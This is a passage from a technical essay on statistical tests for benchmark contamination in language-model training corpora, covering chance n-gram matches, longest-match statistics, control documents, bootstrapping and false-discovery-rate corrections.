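Another problem with using a published entropy estimate for h is that it is usually Shannon entropy, the average of −log₂ P(s), whereas chance matches depend on collision entropy, −log₂ Σ P(s)². Collision entropy is never larger and can be much smaller, because squaring gives common strings more weight. Suppose 1% of strings are stock formulas, drawn equally from a list of 1,000, and the other 99% are drawn equally from 2⁵⁰ possibilities. The Shannon entropy is 49.7 bits, which would imply about 0.001 matches per string in a trillion positions. The true average is about 100,000. Nearly all of these matches come from the formulas,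 each of which occurs about 10 million times. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the other strings has any match.

It is therefore better to calculate an expected count for the particular string that matched. A language model assigns each token a probability given the preceding ones, and multiplying these gives an estimate of P(s), the probability of the string s. The expected number of occurrences in a corpus of N tokens is about N × P(s). Suppose one 13-token string has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁵ and another, from a standard software licence, has a probability of 2⁻²⁰. A trillion tokens should contain the first about 0.00000003 times and the second about 950,000 times. The model must not have been trained on the suspect corpus, because it may then give a leaked item a high probability, as if it were a common phrase.

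Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe a case where the strings were far too short. They were assembling Russian and English training data for a model that detects unsafe prompts and replies, and compared candidate rows with four held-out test sets. A rule based on character 4-grams removed 92–96% of the candidates, so they switched to word 3-grams. The high removal rate is unsurprising given the formula. Even if each character carried three bits, a 4-gram would carry only 12, so a given one would occur by chance about once in every 4,096 characters. One of the test sets alone has 11,879 rows, so almost any sentence would share many 4-grams with it. Short items can also match in full by chance. The later audit found three exact matches in the two Russian test sets used during development, all of them two-word greetings.

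### How many long strings should be new

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, use similar reasoning to derive a lower bound on the share of n-grams in an independent text that should be new. Their corpus, the Pile, has 334 billion tokens. They first assume that no token ever has a probability above q, given the ones before it. An n-gram then matches any particular string in the corpus with probability at most qⁿ. The corpus, C, contains at most |C| different n-grams, where |C| is its number of tokens, so

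P(new) ≥ 1 − |C| × qⁿ

They apply the limit q to only a share r of the tokens in each n-gram and treat the rest as fully predictable, because some tokens in real text are almost certain, such as the end of a fixed phrase. This replaces qⁿ with q^(rn). With r = 0.9 and 1.8 bits per token, so that q = 2^(−1.8) = 0.29, they conclude that almost all n-grams of 23 or more tokens should be new.

The figure of 23 comes from an error in the last line of the derivation. If ℓ = −log q, then q^(rn) equals exp(−rnℓ), but Merrill and colleagues print exp(n(log r − ℓ)). The printed version reaches 99% new at 23 tokens. At that length the correct version gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative. It guarantees 34% new at 24 tokens and reaches 99% at 28. Their conclusion that the Pile's validation set overlaps with its training set beyond chance still holds, because a quarter of the validation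 documents share a 50-gram with the training data, and the correct bound puts the chance of a match at about 10⁻¹³ per 50-gram.

The step from 1.8 bits to q = 0.29 is weaker, because the 1.8 bits are an entropy, which is an average, while q is a maximum. If the most likely next token has probability 0.7 and nine others share the remaining 0.3 equally, the entropy is still 1.8 bits. With q = 0.7, the bound would not reach 99% until about 97 tokens. This is a worst case, in which every uncertain token is the most likely one, but stock phrases come close to it.

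For shorter strings, the bound is very loose. At 13 tokens, the correct version subtracts 153,000 from 1, so it allows any share of the 13-grams to be new, from none to all. This is mainly because the derivation adds up the probabilities of matching each string in the corpus, and this sum can be far greater than 1 even though a probability cannot. The derivation also treats 90% of the tokens as being as predictable as the assumption allows, and the rest as completely predictable. If tokens carried 4.8 bits on average instead, the same sum for 13-grams would be about 0.00000005, and nearly all of them would be new. The bound can therefore support a claim that a long match is not due to chance, but it cannot show that a short match is due to chance.

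### Why matches come in clumps

A copied passage of L tokens produces L − n + 1 n-gram matches. Chance matches can also occur in clumps, because a match often extends beyond the first n tokens. If each matching n-gram is followed by another with probability c, the number of n-grams in a clump has a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − c).

Suppose a test item and a corpus are expected to share 0.1 clumps by chance, and c is 0.9. Clumps then average ten n-grams, so the expected number of matching n-grams is 1. A test that treats the matches as independent uses a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which gives a probability of about one in nine million for ten or more matches. The correct probability is about 4%, because a single clump of average size already contains ten matches.

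Lippert, Huang and Waterman (2002), in *Distributional regimes for the number of k-word matches between two random sequences*, work out the distribution of the number of matches for DNA. When the strings being matched are long enough that matches are rare, the distribution is approximately compound Poisson, meaning the number of clumps of matches follows a Poisson distribution and each clump has a random size. When the strings are short and matches are common, the distribution is usually normal. When the strings are single letters and all letters are equally common, the distribution can be neither. They warn that using one distribution for every case "could easily create serious errors in estimating significance".

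*Mash* mostly avoids clumps because its default sample of 1,000 k-mers is scattered over a whole genome, so few of them overlap. A benchmark question has so few n-grams that a sample of 1,000 would include all of them, and the clumps would remain.

### The longest match

Another solution is to test the length of the longest match instead of the number of matches. Waterman and Vingron (1994), in *Sequence Comparison Significance and Poisson Approximation*, explain how to do this for DNA and protein sequences. They count a match of at least t letters only if the letters just before it differ, so each clump counts once, at its left end. Let π be the probability that two random letters match. For sequences of a and N letters, the expected number of clumps, ignoring small corrections at the ends, is

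λ = (1 − π) × a × N × π^t

The factor 1 − π is the probability that the preceding letters differ. The number of clumps is approximately Poisson, so

P(longest match ≥ t) ≈ 1 − e^(−λ)

This is an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities. To apply it to text, we can set π to 2^(−h). The table shows the results for a 100-token item and a trillion-token corpus.

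| Bits per token | Equivalent number of equally likely tokens | Typical longest chance match | Shortest match with a p-value below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 28 | 10 tokens | 12 tokens |
| 2.4 | 5.3 | 19 tokens | 23 tokens |
| 1.8 | 3.5 | 26 tokens | 30 tokens |

The GPT-3 rule flags an item for a single shared 13-gram. This would be reasonable if the first row were right, but if either of the other rows were right, the rule would flag most clean items of this length. A 50-token match has a negligible p-value in all three rows.

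Longer strings are more likely to miss edited copies, however. If someone edits a leaked item so that each token survives with probability 0.95, an n-gram survives with probability 0.95ⁿ, the same relation that *Mash Screen* uses for mutations. That is 66% for an 8-gram but only 24% for a 28-gram. Sequence analysts deal with this by allowing mismatches within a match and scoring it, adding for each matching pair of letters and subtracting for each mismatch. The best score has approximately the same distribution as the longest exact match, with different constants in place of π and 1 − π. The average score for two random letters must be negative, because a positive average would give long unrelated sequences high scores simply because they are long. The result does not cover insertions and deletions, for which Waterman and Vingron estimate the constants from data.

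### Which assumptions text violates

The basic versions of these methods assume that letters are independent and that each letter's probability is constant. Real DNA does not satisfy this exactly either. Forêt, Kantorovitz and Burden (2006), in *Asymptotic behaviour and optimal word size for exact and approximate word matches*, tested counting shared strings on human genome sequences. The best string length was about the same as for random sequences, and the counts still ranked sequences well by relatedness. They caution, however, that dependence between letters may affect the significance of a count. A similarity measure can therefore rank texts usefully even when its p-values are wrong.

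Tokens in text depend strongly on one another, even over long distances. Once two passages have shared ten tokens, they are probably using the same formula or quoting the same source, so the eleventh is much more likely to match. If tokens were independent, the length of the existing match would not change this probability. Scheibner and colleagues observed a related effect within texts. As a model is given more of a text, it predicts a growing share of the next tokens with near certainty, and such tokens add almost nothing to the evidence against chance.

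Dębowski measured how far real text departs from the theory by finding the longest string that occurs twice in the same text. If letters were independent, the length of this string should grow in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the text. In 35 texts in English, French and German, it grew approximately as the cube of log n. His fitted curves give a longest repeat of about 94 characters in a million characters of Shakespeare's plays, compared with about 10 when the plays' characters are put in random order.

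Dębowski proves that growth this fast is impossible if the probability of the next n characters, given everything before them, always falls at least exponentially with n. Merrill and colleagues assume something similar for tokens, but they need it only for an item that is independent of the corpus, so repeats within Shakespeare's works do not refute their assumption. Dębowski also notes that such growth is compatible with a positive Shannon entropy rate, so an average of one bit per character does not guarantee that long repeats are rare.

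McCoy and colleagues found such repeats in a Wikipedia training set. It contains 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and one run of 100 words occurs in it 56 times. Even at 1.8 bits per token, the formula gives almost no chance of a single such coincidence. This correctly rules out independence, since Wikipedia's editors reused a template. An article on another year's race that was never in the training set would probably match it in the same way.

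## Building a null model from real text: resampling and control documents

Formulas that assume words are independent miss innocent overlap like that between the Boat Race articles. An analyst can measure such overlap by taking text that cannot contain a leaked benchmark item, comparing it with the corpus in the same way as the benchmark, and using the results as the null distribution. The hard part is choosing the text, because any source of overlap that it shares with the benchmark counts as chance, and any source found only in the benchmark can look like a leak.

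### Five ways to generate innocent overlap

The crudest method is to shuffle the words of a test item. "Plastic bags floating in the ocean" might become "the bags ocean in plastic floating", which contains almost no phrase that anyone would write. Shuffled items share single words with a corpus but very few longer n-grams, so when they serve as the baseline, every ordinary phrase counts as evidence of a leak.

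Sampling text from n-gram frequencies keeps some word order. A trigram model picks each word according to how often it follows the previous two. If the frequencies come from the suspect corpus, every 3-gram the model generates occurs in that corpus, so 3-gram containment under the null is always 100% and a test at that length can never detect excess overlap. For longer strings, the model underestimates chance overlap. Real writers might complete a 13-word legal formula half the time once they have written its first two words. A trigram model that picks each correct next word with probability 0.3 would complete it with probability 0.3¹¹, or about two in a million, and the test would then flag ordinary legal wording as a leak.

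A language model writes much more realistic text, but it may have memorised parts of the corpus. Merrill and colleagues generated text with Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. In text from the largest model, 7% of 10-grams occurred in the Pile, compared with 2% in human writing that postdates the Pile, and the longest copied run was 376 tokens. The share of matching 10-grams rose to 29% at a temperature of 0.5, which makes the model favour likely words more strongly. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* that asking Llama 3.1 models for original text cut their overlap with the web from around 16% to around 6%. An analyst could therefore make a benchmark look clean or leaked by changing the prompt used to generate the control documents.

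Real documents avoid these problems. McCoy and colleagues used held-out text, which comes from the same collection as the training data but was not used for training. It has the same genres, topics, templates and quotations as the training data, but also the same duplicates. If a web page exists in two copies, one may go into the training set and the other into the held-out set, and the null model then includes complete copies in its estimate of chance overlap.

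Re-pairing real texts is another form of document resampling. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, studied a test that gives a model the start of a mathematics problem and checks whether it reproduces the rest. To see how much of the resemblance came from shared style, Anand compared each completion with the endings of other problems of similar length. This null model explained 21% of the test's 384 flags, less than the 30% Anand had predicted. In most of the remaining cases with short endings, the start of the problem largely determined how it ended. Re-pairing preserves a benchmark's house style but doesn't account for how predictable an ending is from the start of the same problem.

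The remaining option is control text that people wrote after the corpus was collected. It can quote older text and reuse its stock phrases, but the corpus cannot contain a copy of it.

| Source of the null text | What it preserves | What it counts as chance |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tokens | The item's length and words | Shared words |
| N-gram frequencies | Short phrases | Short phrases and accidental combinations of them |
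| A language model | Grammar, topic and common formulas | Also whatever the model has memorised |
| Held-out documents | Genre, topic, templates and duplicates | Also complete copies |
| Later human text | Genre, formulas and quotations, if well matched | Reuse of older text, but not copies of the item |

### How much later text overlaps with an older corpus

Merrill and colleagues compared the Pile with 500 documents from its validation set and another 500 from Reddit and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date. They kept the first 1,000 tokens of each document.

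| Measure | Validation documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| Share a 50-gram with the training set | 25.0% | At least one document |
| Share a 100-gram | 13.6% | None |
| Match in full | 2.4% | None |
| Longest match | 1,000 tokens | 66 tokens |
| Average length of the match ending at each token | 29.94 tokens | 4.74 tokens |

The percentages for the validation set correspond to 125, 68 and 12 documents. Merrill and colleagues attribute this overlap to contamination and therefore use the later documents as their baseline. If the validation set were the null model, a benchmark in which 20% of items shared a 50-gram with the corpus would appear less contaminated than average.

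In the later text, 98% of 10-grams were new. The other 2% amounts to about 20 matching 10-grams per 1,000-token document, so a rule that flagged a document for one shared 10-gram would flag many clean ones. The longest match in the 500 controls was 66 tokens. For a comparison of this size, the longest-match formula for independent text predicts only about 32 tokens, even at 1.8 bits per token. Quotation or boilerplate, which only real text includes, probably accounts for the difference. A comparable new document with a match longer than 66 tokens would rank above every control.

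Aerni and colleagues studied other genres, comparing human writing from May 2024 or later with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022. The human writing consisted of 1,000 short stories and 1,000 plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. For each text, they calculated the share of characters that belong to a string of at least 50 characters found word for word in the web text. The median share was zero in all three genres, although almost every text contained a 30-character match. A small language model predicted the matching 50-character snippets more easily than the others, as one would expect of stock phrases.

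For the film reviews, however, the mean was over 7%. Aerni and colleagues attribute this to plagiarism. They checked the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other sites. These copies probably explain only part of the mean. If the mean is a simple average over all reviews, those 135 contribute at most 3.1 percentage points, and the rest average about 4%. Partial copying may account for some of the overlap in the rest, but nobody checked them by hand.

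Texts can also match without copying when they share a long proper name. *Data Portraits* (2023) compared new text from the New York Times with the Pile. It found no long chains of matches, but one matching 50-character string was the name of a US agency, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

These baselines do not transfer from one corpus or genre to another. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports searches for the same reference texts in the Pile and in Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens. In solutions that use improvised tools for practical problems, 25% of 5-grams occurred in the Pile and 40% in Dolma. In single lines of poetry, the figures were 49% and 64%. Control text must therefore match the benchmark's genre, and the analyst must search for both in the same corpus.

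### Why to resample documents and not tokens

The bootstrap can estimate the margin of error of a measured overlap rate. With real text, the element-level bootstrap described earlier greatly underestimates this margin because it treats elements as independent.

A set of 100 control documents, each 1,000 tokens long, might include one complete copy of an older page and 99 documents that share nothing with the corpus. Each document has 993 8-grams, so 1% of the 99,300 8-grams match. Resampling individual 8-grams gives a 95% interval of 0.94% to 1.06%. Resampling whole documents gives 0% to 3%, because a resample may include the copied document several times or not at all. The wider interval is the right one because the data contain only one instance of copying, and another 100 documents might easily contain none or three.

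The same problem arises between documents that share a source. If a sample included 50 of the Boat Race articles, their template would produce 50 matching documents but only one independent piece of evidence. The analyst should therefore group documents that share a template, an original page or a question writer, and resample the groups. For k groups of m items each, the variance of an observed rate p is

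p(1 − p)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. If ρ is 0, the variance is the same as for km independent items. If ρ is 1, the second factor equals m and the variance is p(1 − p)/k, as if each group were a single item.

Taking many passages from one control document does not solve the problem. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares books in a model's training data with later books by the same authors, using heavily overlapping 50-token windows. The paper uses the highest score in the control book as a threshold and describes it as a measured maximum. It does not calculate a false positive rate, because the windows are not a random sample from any population.

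### A worked test

The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 60 questions, three written from each of 20 source documents. The suspect corpus ends in December 2024. The benchmark's authors write 99 control questions in the same format and of similar length, each from a different document published in 2025. The analyst calculates the containment of every question's 8-grams in the corpus. Before looking at the results, the analyst decides to call a question "high-overlap" if its containment is at least 0.5.

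| Containment | Control questions | Benchmark questions | P-value at this containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 10 | 0.01 |

The p-value for a benchmark question comes from its rank among the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls with containment at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

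For a containment of 0.8, one control is at least as high, so p = (1 + 1)/(1 + 99) = 0.02. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the benchmark question itself. If the question is clean and the controls are well matched, its containment is another draw from the same distribution, and all 100 ranks are equally likely. The p-value is then 0.02 or less at most 2% of the time. This argument does not require defining a universe, modeling word frequencies or assuming that n-grams are independent, because all of these affect the controls in the same way. It does require exchangeability, which means that swapping the clean question with any control would not change the probabilities of the results. Ties, which occur because many questions have zero containment, only make the test more conservative.

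The smallest possible p-value is 1/100, even for a question that the corpus contains in full. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that all rank-based p-values have such a limit, and that the p-values depend on one another when many items share the same controls. In this example, if the controls happened to have unusually low overlap with the corpus, all 60 questions would look suspicious.

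Of the benchmark's 60 questions, 15 (25%) have high overlap, compared with three of the 99 controls (3%). But those 15 questions come from only five source documents, because in this example the three questions from a document always fall on the same side of the threshold. The analyst should therefore count documents. Eight of the 119 documents have high overlap, five of them from the benchmark. If the benchmark is clean and the controls are well matched, the high-overlap documents should be spread at random between the two groups. The hypergeometric formula then gives a probability of 0.0034 that five or more of the eight belong to the benchmark. The formula works here, although it fails for n-grams, because the full list of documents is known and each is equally likely to carry the benchmark label. Counting the 159 questions separately would give a p-value of 0.00004, about 90 times too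 small.

To estimate the size of the difference, the analyst bootstraps the documents:

1. Draw 20 benchmark documents with replacement, keeping all three questions from each.
2. Draw 99 control documents with replacement.
3. Subtract the control group's high-overlap rate from the benchmark's.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

The observed difference is 22 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 to 43 points. The overlap is therefore very unlikely to be due to the kind of chance that the controls represent, but its size is uncertain. Resampling individual questions would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 11 to 34 points. Reducing the uncertainty would take more documents, since more questions from the same 20 would hardly help.

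If no control has high overlap, every bootstrap resample gives a control rate of zero, so the bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in that rate. With 99 controls, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

### When control text misleads

Later text often quotes older text that may be in the corpus. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the report on GPT-3, gives an example of a false positive in which a Wikipedia article in a test set quotes one line from a book. Cooper and colleagues exclude quotations from their controls once a web search has confirmed an earlier source. One control book, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Excluding these quotations suits their question of whether a model has memorised a passage, because a model can memorise Poe from the original.

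A test for leaked benchmark items should normally keep quotations, because benchmark authors quote old text too and the null model should include this innocent overlap. If the three high-overlap controls in the worked example contained quotations and the analyst removed them, the document-level p-value would fall from 0.0034 to 0.0001, although the benchmark hadn't changed. Any exclusion has to apply to both the benchmark and the controls. There is a stronger case for removing plagiarised control items if the benchmark's authors demonstrably wrote original questions, because the controls then contain copying that the benchmark does not. Keeping these items makes the test conservative, so it is safest to report the result with and without them.

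Changes in topic can bias the test in the other direction. Later text mentions people, products and events that did not exist when the corpus was collected, which lowers its overlap and can make a clean older benchmark look leaked by comparison. Aerni and colleagues observed a related effect in news articles written by language models. Articles about events from before the models' training cut-off overlapped with the web almost twice as much as articles about later events, although memorisation may explain part of the difference. Anand cites studies in which methods for recognising a model's training data performed near chance once researchers controlled for such shifts.

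The best way to limit drift is to match controls by subject and choose subjects that change slowly, such as school mathematics. An analyst can also compare control items written soon after the corpus was collected with items written a year or two later. If the later ones overlap less, the controls are drifting, and the analyst should rely on the earliest ones. This check can miss a sudden change at the cut-off date.

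Machine-written text is a newer problem, because control text that includes it will overlap too much and may hide a leak. Aerni and colleagues found that, on average, 7% to 15% of the text from the language models they tested consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that were already on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) illustrates why filtering out machine-written text is difficult. A detector threshold with a false positive rate of 1% on benchmark samples of human writing flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones from before 2022, when nearly all flags should be false. Commissioning new questions from known authors avoids most of this uncertainty. The detector's results also show why controls must be matched, since an error rate measured on one kind of text can be badly wrong for another.

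Control items may also lack the benchmark's templates. Anand counted 6,519 occurrences of "Express your answer as a common fraction" in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open language model. A mathematics benchmark that uses this phrase will share it with the corpus even if no problem leaked, while newly written controls without it will not. There are two ways to deal with this:

- *Use new items from the same series.* Anand used the 2026 edition of AIME, an annual mathematics competition, which has the same format as earlier editions. Even new competition problems are not always original, however, as researchers found similar versions of several 2025 problems that were online before that year's contest.
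- *Remove the template before comparing.* Many benchmarks have a training split, a set of practice items in the same format. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, delete every 13-gram that also occurs in the training split from their list of test n-grams, along with common exam instructions. In a test with controls, the same deletions must apply to the control items.

Sometimes no closely matched control documents exist. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and can't write new ones to use as controls. They suggest using a broader control group, such as other mysteries or English prose in general, and qualifying the claim. A significant result then means only that the overlap is greater than in that broader group, and the difference may be due to genre.

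### Whether contamination studies report such p-values

No published contamination study appears to report a p-value for the overlap between a benchmark's text and a training corpus, though this is based on three searches of the preprint literature that were not exhaustive. Developers still rely on thresholds and inspection.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) checks what share of a test item's 50-character strings occur in a corpus. It labels the item clean below 20%, dirty at 80% or above, and suspicious in between, without using a null model. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports verified contamination in 17 of the 159.6 million documents in a synthetic corpus. Its developers also found 190 matches with SQuAD, but read them and dismissed them as false positives. Reading the matches can be more informative than a p-value when there are only 190, but it depends on the reader's judgement and becomes impractical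 for hundreds of thousands.

Nguyen and colleagues flag a training document if it shares at least three distinct 13-grams with a benchmark and these make up at least 0.1% of the document's 13-grams. The second condition matters only for documents with more than 3,000 distinct 13-grams, because three matches are already 0.1% of 3,000. The rule flagged 341,554 documents for HumanEval and 303,558 for MBPP, both benchmarks of programming problems. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that large code collections naturally contain snippets of common programming problems, and they call this "source overlap" to distinguish it from a leak of the test set. This explanation is plausible, and newly written programming problems of the same kind could serve as controls to test it. If they matched as many documents, the explanation would be well supported.

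Anand's search of the OLMo 2 corpus also lacks a control. Anand took strings from the middle of problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and searched for them in the corpus. Of the problems long enough to test, 183 of 346 had a match for a 15-word string and 77 of 219 had a match for a 25-word string. Anand considers a chance match of 25 words very unlikely, and the 2% match rate for much shorter strings in Merrill and colleagues' later text supports this. But that text consists of Reddit posts and scientific papers, and Merrill and colleagues searched a different corpus. Searching for strings from the 2026 AIME problems in the same way would provide a closer baseline.

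Published p-values in this field concern other quantities. Cooper and colleagues, for example, apply the worked example's rank formula to the probability that a model generates a passage. They tested OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and, as controls, 5,000 from entries dated after its cut-off. When the model had to continue a passage for ten tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages exactly. The controls implied a false positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation would be expected even without training on the passages. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single control match behind the second figure turned out to be text that was in the training data.

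*Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) also compares texts, but it compares a model's completions with the original test items, and it contrasts prompts that name the dataset with prompts that don't. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) and *HRM-Text* (2026) report significance tests, but these test whether overlap raised a model's scores.

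## A significant overlap, a large overlap and many tests at once

Even with well-matched controls, a p-value measures only how surprising an overlap would be if the benchmark were clean. Readers of a benchmark score also need to know how large the excess overlap is and which items account for it. Each of these requires a separate calculation.

### When a trivial excess is significant

Suppose a null model predicts 10,000 shared n-grams and a search finds 10,500, an excess of 5%. If the matches are rare and independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The excess is then five standard deviations, with a p-value of about four in ten million. The table shows the same 5% excess for three amounts of text.

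| Expected matches | Matches found | Standard deviations above expectation | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 10,500 | 5 | 0.0000004 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | 50 | 10⁻⁵³⁶ |

The 500 extra n-grams in the middle row may not matter in practice. A 57-word question contains 50 8-grams, so ten fully copied questions would account for all 500. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so ten more correct answers would raise a model's score by 0.07 percentage points.

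The p-value also assumes that the expected number is exactly right. If the analyst estimated it from control text with a standard error of 5%, the uncertainty is about 510 n-grams instead of 100, and an excess of 500 is no longer significant.

Kilgarriff showed that significance can mislead when there is plenty of data. He randomly split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two equal collections and tested whether each word was equally frequent in both. If words were random draws, the test's error term would average 0.5. It averaged 18.8 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for words ranked below about 41,000th. The collections differed only by chance, but the most common words gave the test the most data and so produced the most significant differences.

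A threshold on size can therefore work better than a significance test. Kilgarriff cites Korhonen and colleagues, who wanted a program to learn which grammatical constructions each verb allows. They found that a cut-off on relative frequency filtered out errors better than two hypothesis tests did. Developers' cut-offs on containment are also thresholds on size.

### The affinity index

The Jaccard coefficient, J, is an unreliable measure of an overlap's size because its chance value depends on the sizes of the two sets. Mainali and colleagues (2022) show that in a universe of 100 items, a J of 0.6 can mean a strong positive or a strong negative association, depending on those sizes. The table shows three worked cases.

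| Sizes of the two sets | Shared elements | Expected by chance | J | Affinity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 15 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 76 and 76 | 57 | 57.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 80 and 80 | 60 | 64 | 0.6 | −∞ |

Two sets of 80 elements in a universe of 100 must share at least 60, so the last pair has the smallest possible overlap. Independent sets of that size would overlap this little only 0.7% of the time.

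The last column gives the affinity index, which Mainali and colleagues propose as a replacement. Leave the first set as it is, and let the second include each element of the first with probability p₁ and every other element with probability p₂. The affinity, α, is the logarithm of an odds ratio:

α = log { [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)] }

It is zero if the sets are independent and positive if the second set favours elements of the first. With the margins fixed at a and b in a universe of m, the probability of sharing k elements is proportional to

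(a choose k) × (m − a choose b − k) × e^(αk)

This is the noncentral hypergeometric distribution, which becomes the ordinary hypergeometric when α is zero. The index is the value of α at which the expected overlap equals the observed overlap.

For two sets of four that share three elements in a universe of 10, the index is 2.3, which is an odds ratio of about 10. The odds that an element is in the second set are therefore about ten times as high if it is in the first set than if it is not. *CooccurrenceAffinity* (Mainali and Slud, 2025) adds four types of confidence interval, and the most cautious one for this odds ratio runs from 0.4 to 940. The sets are too small to show the strength of the association, or even its direction.

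The index applies only partly to text because, like the hypergeometric p-value, it assumes that all elements are equally likely and depends on the chosen universe. For the same two sets of four elements, it rises from 2.3 to 5.2 in a universe of 100 and to 7.6 in a universe of 1,000.

Comparing many items with a single corpus avoids this problem, but the index then adds almost nothing to containment, C. The odds ratio in the observed data is

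[k/(a − k)] × [(m − a − b + k)/(b − k)]

When a test item is compared with a huge corpus, the factor on the right is practically the same for every item. The factor on the left equals C/(1 − C), so the index ranks items in the same order as containment does.

It also becomes infinite for an item the corpus contains in full, whether the item has three n-grams or 300. Mainali and Slud cap such values and recommend reporting the finite end of a one-sided 95% interval. If n-grams were independent, the interval for p₁ would start at 37% for the item with three n-grams and at 99% for the one with 300.

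The affinity index works better for comparing documents, because the full set of documents is known. In the worked test with control text, 5 of 20 benchmark documents and 3 of 99 control documents had high overlap. The odds ratio is again about 10, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 73. Madrigal-Roca and Kelly used the index alongside the bootstrap test in their monkeyflower study. A contamination report could likewise give both an effect size and a p-value.

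### Testing thousands of items

An analyst can test each item separately to find out which ones leaked. If all of MMLU's 14,042 questions were clean, testing each at the 5% level could still flag about 700 on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of one or more false flags at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The analyst then flags a question only if its p-value is at most 0.05/14,042, or about 0.0000036.

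Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the rank formula for control text also applies to random resamples. If r of B resamples are at least as extreme as the observed result, the p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1). A bootstrap therefore needs about 281,000 resamples per question, or nearly four billion for the whole benchmark. A computer may be able to run that many, but the rank-based test would need as many control questions, far more than anyone is likely to commission.

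The p-values of zero that the published bootstrap can return are especially harmful here, because they stay zero after any correction for multiple tests. In an example by Phipson and Smyth, 1,000 resamples for each of 30,000 genes would give about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect. On MMLU, 1,000 resamples per question would give about 14 zeros even if every question were clean.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict goal. Their procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, which Chung and colleagues used to check their approximations. For T tests and a limit of 5%, it works as follows:

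1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/T.
3. Flag the items at that rank and all lower ranks.

Their example is a heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons, whose four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0033, so only three results pass. The fourth, a reduction in deaths, passes under the new procedure because 0.0095 is below 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.013.

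This procedure can also fail when there are too few controls. In the worked test with 60 benchmark questions and 99 controls, the corpus contained ten questions in full, and each had the smallest possible p-value, 0.01. The threshold at rank 10 is 0.05 × 10/60 = 0.0083, so the procedure flags nothing. With a limit of 10%, it flags 13 questions. With 119 controls, it would flag the ten questions at 5% if none of the extra controls matched in full. Bonferroni would need 1,199 controls to flag them.

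### Items that share a source

The original proof requires the tests of clean items to be independent. Tests of questions written from the same source are not independent, because if many websites have copied a passage, all the questions that include it will match.

*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the guarantee to tests with a form of positive dependence. Roughly, this requires that a high overlap for one clean item never makes high overlaps for other items less likely, which is plausible for questions with a common source. For other kinds of dependence, the paper divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T. For MMLU this sum is about 10, so a limit of 5% becomes 0.5%. One-sided tests are again the better choice, since *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) cites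 recent proofs that the false discovery rate can exceed the limit when two-sided tests are correlated.

Even if the average share of false flags stays at 5%, the share in a particular benchmark may be very different. A procedure with that average could produce lists with 5% errors every time, or perfect lists 19 times out of 20 and a list made up entirely of false alarms the other time. Shared sources make such extreme outcomes more likely. *On empirical distribution function of high-dimensional Gaussian vector components* (2012) proves that the spread of this share widens as dependence grows. *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* (Sun, 2026) gives a way to estimate the actual share in a given data set. In 1,000 realistic data sets, the estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true share.

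The dependence from sharing one set of controls is less of a problem. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, prove that the procedure stays within its limit if the scores of the controls and the clean items are jointly exchangeable. The worked test fails this condition because three benchmark questions come from each document, while each control comes from a separate one. Testing one question per document would fix this.

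Poorly matched controls can also push the false discovery rate above its limit. When Niu and colleagues used too many long answers as controls for medical question-and-answer records, the rate exceeded the 10% limit in collections where few records had been in the training data.

### How many flags are right

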